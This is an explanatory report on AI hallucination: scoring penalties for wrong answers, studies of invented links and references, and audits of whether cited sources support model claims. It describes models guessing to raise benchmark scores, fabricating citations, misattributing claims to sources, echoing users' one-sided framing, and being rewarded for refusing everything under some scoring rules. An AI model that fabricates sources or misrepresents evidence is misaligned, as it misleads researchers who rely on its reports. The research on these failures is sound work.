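OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many false statements.

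Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, with the size of the penalty stated in the question's instructions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore pays only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point. At 75% it costs 3, and at 90% it costs 9. Ordinary accuracy is the case where *t* is zero and any guess is worth making.

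AA-Omniscience's net score deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold is low for research, because few scientists would want a reference work to include every claim that is slightly more likely true than false. The instructions also don't state the penalty, so a model that applies a stricter standard for knowing an answer lowers its expected score by abstaining at 60% confidence.

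The penalty for wrong answers can decide which model scores higher. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy were 60%. With its 4% hallucination rate, it would answer 1.6% of all questions incorrectly. Fable 5.2 would have 19 points more correct answers and 10.4 points more wrong ones. Fable would score higher as long as the penalty for an error was less than about 1.8 points (19 divided by 10.4), which corresponds to a threshold of about 65%. At a threshold of 75% or 90%, Carbon would win easily. These comparisons assume that neither model changes its behavior when told the penalty, although a good model should.

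Better grading may not solve the problem, because a penalty for wrong answers deters a guess only if the model's confidence in it is low. A model that is 90% confident in its answers but right half the time will still answer when the threshold is 75%, and will lose an average of 1 point per question. HLE's calibration errors suggest that such overconfidence has been common, although faulty answer keys account for some of the measured error. A penalty also won't deter a model from repeating a falsehood it learned from its training data. For example, the misleading slides that FutureHouse suspects are behind HLE's ampule question would make a model confident in a wrong answer.

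The causal claim is also hard for outsiders to test. A benchmark affects a model only if developers train for it or use its scores to choose between versions. Testing the claim directly would require training copies of one model under different grading rules and comparing how often they guess. The public evidence is mixed. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its composite index, so a prominent ranking began to penalize wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro later appeared with its much lower hallucination rate, but Fable 5.1 guessed more than its predecessor under the same kind of ranking.

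Penalties for wrong answers can also reward unhelpful caution. The current composite index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. A model that refused every question would get 5 points, all for avoiding hallucination. GPT-5's results from November 2025 would get slightly less, about 4.9 points, with 3.9 for accuracy and about 1 for avoiding hallucination. Jackson and colleagues suggest halving the net score's penalty to 0.5 points. A model that answered everything with 50% accuracy would then score 25 and stay ahead of one that refused everything. But answering would improve a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right was above one-third, rather than one-half.

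These doubts are about how much of the guessing comes from benchmark scoring and how much would remain under a stated penalty for wrong answers. They don't refute the calculation.

### Memory, search and supplied documents

AA-Omniscience doesn't let models use tools, but most researchers use models that can search or are given the relevant papers. Artificial Analysis argues that memory still matters in those settings because a model has to know what to look for. For example, MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software. A model that doesn't recognize the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

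Google DeepMind's FACTS leaderboard, launched in December 2025, scores these abilities separately. In the memory part, models answer factual questions without tools. In the search part, they all use the same web search tool to answer questions that often require several lookups. In the grounding part, they respond to a request using only a long document they are given. Judge models check that the response addresses the request and that the document supports everything in the response, so a short evasive reply does not pass. In the fourth part, models answer questions about images. The overall score is the average of the four parts.

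| Model | Memory | Search | Grounding in a document | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 61.8% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% | 54.7% | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-best memory score of these five models, the worst search score and the best grounding score. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, gained 13 points on memory and 20 on search but lost 5 on grounding. Knowing more facts did not make it better at keeping to a document, possibly because a model that knows more is more likely to add facts from memory, which the judges mark as unsupported even if they are true.

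Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest memory score by a wide margin, at 30.6%. The score counts only correct answers, so abstentions add nothing, and Claude models of that period abstained more readily than competing models on AA-Omniscience. The low score therefore reflects caution as well as missing knowledge. With a search tool, Opus 4.5 scored within about 2 points of Grok 4, which had scored 28 points higher from memory.

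Google designed the test and its models took the top two places, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation. The models in the table are also about a year old, so their scores are little help in choosing a product now. A researcher who mostly gives a model papers to summarize would still benefit from checking a current grounding score, because the model that did best from memory in this group was only third at staying within the text it was given.

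## Do the sources that models cite exist?

Nearly all the sources that models cite exist when the model can search the web, but far fewer do when it cites from memory. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for references on 42 topics and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were invented. Web search should prevent this, because a model can copy the address of a page it has just found. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, published in April 2026 by Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania, recounts those early results and tests whether search does prevent invented citations.

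### Dead links and invented links

The study covers more than 220,000 links in two sets. The first set comes from answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English from DRBench, a benchmark for deep research agents. Rao and colleagues report results for about 23,000 of the links in this set, which came from ten Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models. The second set contains 168,021 links that three newer models produced in response to 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields.

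Software then requested every page. If the server returned an error or did not respond, the link counted as *broken*. Error 403, which means the server refuses access, did not count because many publishers block automated visitors from pages that open normally for people.

For each broken link, the software checked whether the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, held a copy from any date. The researchers classified the link as *dead* if there was a copy, since the page had once existed, and as *invented* if there was none. The difference matters for repairs because a dead link suggests that the model took a real address from an outdated search index, while an invented one suggests that the model made the address up.

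| System | Links per question | Broken | Dead | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 113 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 4 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 4 | 8.7% | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 7.4% | 0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
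| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 24 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 6 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |

Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the links were broken and 3% to 13% were invented. At these rates, a report from Google's agent would contain about 15 invented links on average, and a report from OpenAI's agent would contain between one and two.

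The two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent working through many steps may blend addresses it has seen into plausible new ones. But Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, so the combined rate mostly reflects that product. Google's agent invented links far more often than the same Gemini model with ordinary search, while OpenAI's agent did so less often than any of OpenAI's four search models. The data therefore show that Google's agent had a problem in 2025, but they are little evidence about deep research agents in general.

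In the second set, the share of broken links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the widest spread, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. In medicine, GPT-5.1's share was 7.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 5.3%. These figures combine dead and invented links, and medical pages often move or disappear as guidelines change. The links came from the search tools' records, which can include pages that a model retrieved but never cited. Some of the differences between fields may therefore come from outdated search indexes rather than from what the models wrote.

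### Do gaps in the archive make the rates too high or too low?

Rao and colleagues call their invention rates conservative lower bounds. In the same footnote, they concede that the rates could also be too high, because a real page that vanished before the archive saved it will count as invented.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *B* be the share of links that are broken, *S* the share that are broken but have a saved copy, and *k* the fraction of vanished pages that the archive had saved. The true share of dead links is then *S*/*k*, and the true share of invented links is

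*B* − *S*/*k*.

The published rates are *B* − *S*, which assumes that the archive had saved every vanished page (*k* = 1). If it had saved 80%, the invention rate would fall from 13.3% to 12.0% for Google's agent and from 3.5% to 1.9% for OpenAI's. If it had saved 65%, the rate for Google's agent would still be 10.5%, but the rate would be about zero for OpenAI's agent and about 0.5% for both Claude models. The high rate for Google's agent is therefore fairly reliable, but the 3% rate at the bottom of the range could come mostly from vanished pages that the archive hadn't saved.

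The calculation does not change the result for the four OpenAI search models. Together they had about 109 broken links, and the archive held no copies of those pages. If many of the pages had once existed, the archive should have had copies of some. Rao and colleagues say this pattern would fit models that write addresses without taking them from search results, but they cannot confirm it without access to the companies' retrieval systems. A result of exactly zero could also come from a technical fault, such as a tracking code at the end of each address that prevents a match in the archive.

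Other errors make the rates too low. Some sites return an ordinary page for any address, so an invented link to such a site appears to work. Refused requests are a larger problem for researchers. In the second set, sites refused requests for 7% to 17% of each model's links, mostly links to academic publishers and paper-sharing sites such as ScienceDirect, MDPI and ResearchGate. The team opened a sample of links with unclear results in a real browser. Of the 383 that had returned error 403, only 0.3% led to an error page. But 84% led to a paywall or a block on automated visitors, which shows that the publisher's site is running but not that the article exists. The link test is therefore weakest for journal articles, the sources researchers most often need.

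Missing archive copies can inflate only the share of links counted as invented, while refused requests and catch-all pages can hide broken links, whether invented or not. Nobody has measured both kinds of error well enough to say which is larger.

### What happens when models check their own links

Rao and colleagues also turned their test into urlhealth, a free tool with 83 lines of code. They gave it to three models answering 435 of the expert questions, so that the models could test their links and replace broken ones before finishing. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

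These results are probably a little too good. The paper's detailed results list 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, three times the total the paper gives for broken links. The 1.8% is a share of all links the model proposed, including any it removed before its final answer. The tool also could not classify 10% to 20% of the links. In the browser check, 11% of such unclear links were broken. If that proportion holds here, another 1% to 2% of all links were broken but undetected. Even so, the improvement is large for such a simple program.

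A model must also act on the tool's results. In a preliminary test, the much smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 invented links remained, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work.

### Newer models, with and without search

The models in the DRBench comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and later results are better. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the same categories to links from 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. It also applied them to links that models including GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok-4.3 cited in response to 1,000 of these users' prompts. In both sets of links, only 1% to 2% were invented. The questions differ from those in the earlier study and the test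 did not include deep research agents, so newer models may account for only part of the improvement.

Even an estimate of 1% to 2% invented links may be too high. Amani and colleagues found that 95% or more of the cited links came from the search results, and that some of these were counted as invented. A model that copies an address from its search results has not invented it. Either the search tool returned a faulty address or, as the calculation above would suggest, the page was real and the archive had no record of it.

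Search helps only when the model uses it. Given the same 1,000 prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 825 and GPT-5.3-chat for 140. A researcher who assumes that a chatbot has looked up its references may be reading ones it generated from memory.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports an audit of 69,557 citations from ten commercial models in four academic fields. When the prompt did not ask for references, none of 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Every invented reference therefore followed a request for references, which a researcher is likely to make. Accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% for citations that at least three models agreed on, but models probably agree most easily on famous papers, which researchers need the least help to find.

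Training models to search may have made their answers worse when search is unavailable. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares older and newer versions of the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models without internet access. The newer versions cited far more works. They also invented more references per answer in all four comparisons, and several times as many in three of them, though the share of references that were invented did not always rise. One possible explanation is that developers reward models for citing what they find, and the models keep citing when they cannot search.

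Vladimir Gubailovsky reports a contrasting result from a Stanford retest in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more", November 2026). Researchers repeated the prompts from 50 well-known papers about model weaknesses on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, and the newest models almost never invented references. This finding and the one in *ResearchMath-14K* may both be right, since the latter comes from open models answering questions about research mathematics. How often a model invents references from memory depends on the topic as well as the model. In a 2025 mental health study by Linardon and colleagues, summarized by Rao and colleagues, 6% of references on major depression were invented, compared with 28–29% on less-studied disorders.

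### Invented references in published papers

Two audits published in May 2026 tried to count the invented references that end up in the literature, which laboratory tests cannot do. The audits used different methods.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints before formal publication, and from a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The team looked up the title of each reference in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which contained 95.1% of them. The team then used a language model to remove entries that were not academic works, such as news stories, and re-extracted badly parsed titles. These steps left 1.54% of references unmatched, and a Google Scholar search resolved some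 of those.

An unmatched reference could still be real, because no database is complete. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the total number of invented references without labelling any individual one as invented. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They attributed that earlier level to typing errors, parsing faults and obscure sources, and counted only the excess above it as invented. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025.

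The team checked samples by hand and repeated the analysis with different settings. The main assumption is that the rate of ordinary failures would have stayed constant without language models. If that rate had risen by just 0.1 percentage points, for instance because authors began citing more sources that the databases don't cover, the rise would explain more than a third of the excess in PubMed Central. The link with AI is a correlation, but it is consistent, since the excess was larger in arXiv subfields and papers whose writing showed more signs of AI use. The method probably also misses some false references. It tests only titles, so a real title with a false author or identifier passes. It also accepts a title that several papers cite, even if no database holds the work, so an invented reference can pass once enough authors have copied it.

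Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues carried out the other audit, "Fabricated citations", published in *The Lancet*. It covers 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report from the University of Minnesota, describes the method. Software compared each reference that had a PubMed identifier with the record for that identifier. Filters removed harmless discrepancies such as abbreviated titles, and the software then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The audit counted a title found in none of them as fabricated, and a real title with the wrong identifier as an ordinary error.

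The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026, when one paper in 277 contained at least one fabricated reference. In a validation on 500 records, 91% of the references the system flagged were actually fabricated. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 were false alarms. Topaz's team did not measure recall, or what share of all fabricated references the system found, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, said that the published account lacked important details about the method.

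The audit probably missed a large share of invented papers because it skipped the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit could detect one only if a person or software had attached a different article's identifier to the reference.

This helps explain why the audits' results differ so widely for the same archive. Topaz's rate at the end of 2025 was 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With an average of 39 checked references per paper, that is about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues' figure for August 2025 is 0.27%, about 20 times as high. Topaz's count is best read as a minimum, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate depends on a stable baseline. Both show the sharp increase beginning in mid-2024.

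Topaz's team attributes the increase only partly to AI. It also names deliberate misconduct, paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in which journals PubMed Central indexes. In one surgical journal, 11 papers by the same two core authors contained 15 fabricated references on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz told Retraction Watch that many were probably honest mistakes by authors who had not checked an AI tool's output.

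### What published papers reveal about models

An invented reference reaches print only if an author takes it from a model, fails to check it, and gets it past the editors. Leaving other causes aside, the published rate is roughly the product of four quantities:

share of references taken from models × share of those that are invented × share of inventions that authors miss × share that editors miss

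The rate of invented references in published papers doesn't show how often current models invent them. Suppose authors take 4% of their references from a model that invents 20% of them. If authors miss 30% of the inventions and editors miss 80% of those, 0.19% of published references will be invented. The result is the same if authors take 40% of their references from a model that invents only 2%. The published rate can therefore rise while models improve, if more people use them. It also lags, because Topaz's team puts the time from submission to publication at 100 to 200 days, so papers from early 2026 mostly reflect the models of 2025.

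Human checking appears to miss many nonexistent references. In a survey for the 2026 paper *GhostCite*, which Rao and colleagues cite, 87% of researchers said they always verify AI-generated citations, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking them. Among reviewers, 77% did not check references thoroughly. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv pass its moderation, which does not include a systematic audit of reference lists. Of the unmatched references in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% remained in the published journal versions. Papers by single authors and small teams had higher rates of such references than those by large teams, possibly because fewer people read the reference list before submission.

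The published figures are thus good evidence that checking fails, and poor evidence for choosing a model.

### An easy check with less and less to find

Whether the cited source exists is the easiest thing to check automatically about a citation. A reference has a title and often an identifier, large public indexes list most real references, and the check doesn't require understanding the citing paper or the cited one. Topaz's team wants publishers to run this kind of check before peer review begins. In the team's audit, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers.

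Checking whether a source exists still requires care. Jeong's first check of the biomedical citations overstated the number of invented ones more than tenfold, because the software recorded an article as missing whenever a busy database refused a request. The indexes may also become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that nobody can find but that other papers cite.

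For models with search, the greater limitation is that checking whether sources exist now catches few of the bad citations. Almost every article in Jeong's test existed, but 15.9% of the real ones were the wrong paper for the claim. Onweller and colleagues found a similar gap between working links and supported facts. If 2% of a model's citations are invented and another 30% lead to real pages that don't support the claim, a perfect existence check would catch only one bad citation in sixteen. A model that can test its own links could also replace a broken one with any page that opens, which would improve its existence score while leaving the claim unsupported.

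Ranking models by the share of their links that are real also makes little sense when the scores are this high. The difference between 98% and 99% is smaller than the error that gaps in the archive can introduce, and one model may score lower only because it cited more pages that the archive never saved.

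## Do the cited sources support what the model says?

Cited sources often do not support what the model says. In two studies published in May 2026, between 12% and 61% of leading models' citations did not support the claims attached to them. The share varies partly because models differ and partly because researchers count support in different ways.

### From the report to the cited page

Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC gave 14 models a web search tool and asked them to write research reports with citations. The queries came from two existing benchmarks for AI systems that search the web. The researchers split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with its links, using an ordinary program rather than a language model so that the same report always yields the same pairs. Another program fetched the text of every cited page.

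Each pair received three yes-or-no scores. One shows whether the link works. A model judge gave the other two, which show whether the page matches the claim's topic and whether it supports the claim's details. The table shows the results for the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Model | Queries answered with a cited report | Link works | Topic matches | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
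| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
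| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Links worked in at least 94% of cases, and the linked pages matched the topic in 81% to 96%, but they supported the model's claims in only 39% to 77%. GPT-5.4's links almost always led to a page on the right subject, but more than half the time the page did not contain the stated facts. The three models with downloadable weights did worse. They produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of queries, and their sources supported their claims in 24% to 51% of cases.

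### How much of the gap comes from the method?

Several choices in the test probably lower the support scores. One is that the program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that have no citation of their own. Suppose a model writes two sentences of background and then a statistic with a link, and the linked page contains only the statistic. The test records one success and two failures, even if the link was there only to support the statistic. The rule is defensible because many readers would assume that the link covers the whole passage, but it penalizes models that mix cited facts with uncited commentary.

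The support score is also strict, since an omission or an uncertain verdict counts the same as a contradiction. GPT-5 Mini's 38.9% therefore does not mean that it misrepresented 61% of its sources, because some of those pages may support most of a sentence but lack support for one detail.

The length of the page text could matter more. For the topic test, the judge saw at most 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The description of the support test mentions no limit. If the same one applied, a correct citation to a figure deep in a long paper would fail the support test but pass the topic test, since the opening of a paper is enough to identify its subject. That would produce the pattern in the table, but it would not easily explain why Claude Opus 4.5 scored twice as high as GPT-5 Mini, unless GPT-5 Mini cited much longer documents.

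The team reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand, which is enough to reveal a systematic fault in the judge but too few to measure its error rate precisely. If reviewers agreed with 80 verdicts out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate would run from about 71% to 87%. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers agreed with a model judge on 75% of citations, so judging errors could move a support score by many points.

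The paper describes 130 queries, but each model probably received only 30, because every success rate in the table is a multiple of one-thirtieth. For example, 93.3% is 28 out of 30, and no whole number out of 130 gives that percentage. Citations in the same report tend to share faults, so a few unusual reports could noticeably change a model's score. The table is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.2, at 58.8%, is better than Claude Opus 4.6, at 54.2%. The gap between how often sources are on topic and how often they support the claim is much larger and appears for every model.

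### A larger test with a more lenient scale

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Verified Misguidance* and found many unsupported citations. In March and April 2026, they asked ten models with web search, from five companies, 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, which are question-and-answer sites on subjects from medicine to personal finance. They then compared 761,495 sentences with citations against the pages cited.

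A model judge rated each sentence from 1 to 5 on how faithfully it reflected the cited page, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as a failure. Unlike the yes-or-no test, this allowed a sentence with a small distortion to pass. Even so, 30.6% of citations failed. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. About four-fifths of the failures received the lowest rating, meaning the page did not contain the claim at all. The judge agreed well with human annotators on samples of 200 cases.

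A low failure rate per citation still leaves many flawed answers. Claude Sonnet's rate was only 13.1%, but it gave nearly 13 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one that failed.

Seo and colleagues also rated whether each type of source suited the subject. A personal blog, for example, might be acceptable for cooking but not for medicine. GPT-5 chose more suitable sources than Claude Haiku but reported them less accurately. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for Claude Haiku. However, 42.3% of GPT-5's citations failed the faithfulness test, compared with 12.3% of Claude Haiku's.

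On one question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, so a reader could not have told from the answers alone that their citations differed in quality. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and every citation supported its sentence. The models from Google and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed to support the sentences they were attached to.

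Models from the same company had similar results, perhaps because they share a search system. Differences between companies accounted for 88% of the variation in faithfulness, but this figure is rough because it is based on only ten models from five companies. The researchers could retrieve the pages for only 63% of citations and missed many forums and blogs, so they call their failure rates lower bounds. That is plausible for unsuitable sources, but less clear for faithfulness, since a model can report a forum post accurately.

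### Does more searching make citations less accurate?

Onweller and colleagues also tested two models with different limits on the number of tool calls, which are single uses of a tool such as web search. The table shows the share of citations that supported their claims.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
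| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 22. These falls average 42 points, so the paper's "approximately 42%" is also in percentage points. Scores for links and topics stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes it harder for a model to keep track of which source each claim came from.

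The percentages suggest that the evidence for this is weak. If each percentage pools all the citations at that setting, 78.6% could come from as few as 14 citations (11 supported) and 80.0% from as few as 5 (4 supported). With 4 out of 5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 96%, which includes all of Claude's later scores, so its decline could be due to chance.

GPT-5.4's later percentages are consistent with samples of around 100 citations, so the fall from 45.9% to 16.7% is harder to dismiss. But in the main test the model had about 70 link checks per report (2,159 in total, probably over 30 reports), so the score at 150 calls could come from just one or two reports. Between 10 and 100 calls, where the scores are steadier, GPT-5.4 lost only 9 points.

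Even if the decline is real, something other than information overload could have caused it. An agent limited to two tool calls can find little, and may cite sources only for basic facts that many pages confirm. With more searches, it can make more detailed claims, which are easier to get wrong. A better experiment would keep the claims the same and vary only the number of documents the model reads.

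The number of citations in an answer is not a reliable sign of quality. Onweller and colleagues argue that models citing more sources cite them less accurately, but in the larger Stack Exchange test, the failure rate fell from 33.7% in answers with one to five citations to 28.2% in answers with more than 20. One comparison from that test does fit their argument. Perplexity's reasoning model gave half as many citations as its standard model and had a failure rate of 18.0%, compared with 34.1% for the standard model.

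### Citation recall and citation precision

Scoring each citation separately misses claims that have no citation and claims that need two sources together. Many studies therefore measure both *citation recall*, the share of claims whose cited sources together support them, and *citation precision*, the share of citations that help to support their claims. *InsightRAG* (2026) counts a citation toward precision if it supports the claim alone or if the claim would lose its support without it.

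*Wyvern* (2026) gives the formulas. Let *N* be the number of claims and *Rᵢ* the set of sources cited for claim *i*. Let *f*(*i*, *R*) be 1 if the sources in *R* together support claim *i*, and 0 otherwise. Then

citation recall = (*f*(1, *R*₁) + … + *f*(*N*, *R_N*)) / *N*.

Precision is the fraction of citations that count. A citation to source *k* counts if *f*(*i*, *Rᵢ*) = 1 and either *k* alone supports the claim or the remaining sources do not.

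Imagine a paragraph about a new drug with five claims and six citations:

| Claim | Sources cited | What the sources contain |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 400 patients | A | A gives this number |
| The drug worked in adults but not in children | B, C | B covers only adults, C only children |
| The most common side effect was nausea | D, E | D reports this, E does not mention side effects |
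| The benefit lasted two years | F | F found a benefit but followed patients for six months |
| Most hospitals now use the drug | none | |

The sources support the first three claims, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Citations A, B, C and D count toward precision. E does not count because D is sufficient without it, and F does not count because it does not support its claim, so precision is 4/6, or 67%.

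A test that scores each citation separately, like Onweller and colleagues', would give this paragraph 2/6, or 33%. A and D would pass, but B and C would fail because neither contains the whole claim. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives half a point for partial support. If F earned half a point, recall would rise to 3.5/5, or 70%. The same paragraph can therefore score from 33% to 70% depending on the test, so comparing percentages from different studies can be misleading.

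Neither measure is enough on its own. If the model deleted every citation except A, precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 20%. Recall better shows a researcher how much of a text the sources can confirm. Low precision mainly means that the researcher opens pages that don't help.

### DeepTRACE: unsupported statements and one-sided answers

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, ICLR 2026) compares every statement in an answer with every source the system lists, not just the sources cited for that statement. It builds two grids, each with a row for each statement and a column for each source. A cell in the citation grid is 1 if the statement cites the source, and a cell in the support grid is 1 if a model judge finds that the source supports the statement.

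*Citation accuracy* is the share of citations that have a 1 in the support grid. *Citation thoroughness* is the share of supporting links between statements and sources that the answer cites. In the paper's example, an answer has seven statements, five sources and seven citations. Four of the citations are correct, so the answer's citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support grid contains ten 1s, so the answer's citation thoroughness is 4/10. Low thoroughness isn't necessarily a fault, since a statement that five sources support may need only one citation.

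The team put 303 questions to public AI search products and deep research agents. The results describe these products as they were on August 27, 2025. A statement is *unsupported* if it addresses the question but none of the listed sources supports it. An answer to a debate question is *one-sided* if it doesn't include at least one statement for each side.

| Product | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements | One-sided answers |
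|---|---|---|---|
| You.com search | 68.3% | 30.8% | 51.6% |
| Bing search | 65.8% | 23.1% | 48.7% |
| Perplexity search | 49.0% | 31.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.5 search | 39.8% | 47.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |

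The paper summarizes citation accuracy as 40% to 80%, but two products missing from this table scored below that range: GPT-5 with ordinary search, at 31.4%, and another You.com agent, at 39.3%. GPT-5's deep research agent had the best citation accuracy and the fewest unsupported statements. Most of the other agents had far more unsupported statements than the search products, even when their citation accuracy was similar.

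Some of these figures may be unreliable. For Perplexity's agent, 58% of citations were accurate, yet the listed sources supported only 2.5% of its relevant statements. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a citation is accurate only if the statement it accompanies is supported. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. The software could not read about 15% of the pages, so a statement supported only by a paywalled page would look unsupported. The judge's support verdicts correlated at 0.62 with human verdicts on 100 cases, which the paper describes as moderate agreement.

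Checking citations can't detect one-sided answers. The 168 debate questions came from ProCon, a website that presents arguments for and against contested positions. Many contain an assumption, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A model could answer with five accurate citations to evidence against alternative energy and leave out all the evidence for it. GPT-5's agent gave one-sided answers even when the researchers asked about the same debate from opposite directions, so its answers followed the user's framing.

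The measure is crude. The question about alternative energy explicitly asks for reasons for one side, and an answer counts as balanced if it includes a single sentence for the other side.

### Missing evidence or missing citations?

An unsupported claim may be one the model made up, or one it found in a document but didn't cite. Amani and colleagues separated these cases by comparing the claims in chatbot answers with all the pages the search returned. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims matched only pages the model had found but not cited. At least 15% to 20% matched none of the pages, and presumably came from the model's memory. Those claims also scored worse on factual accuracy.

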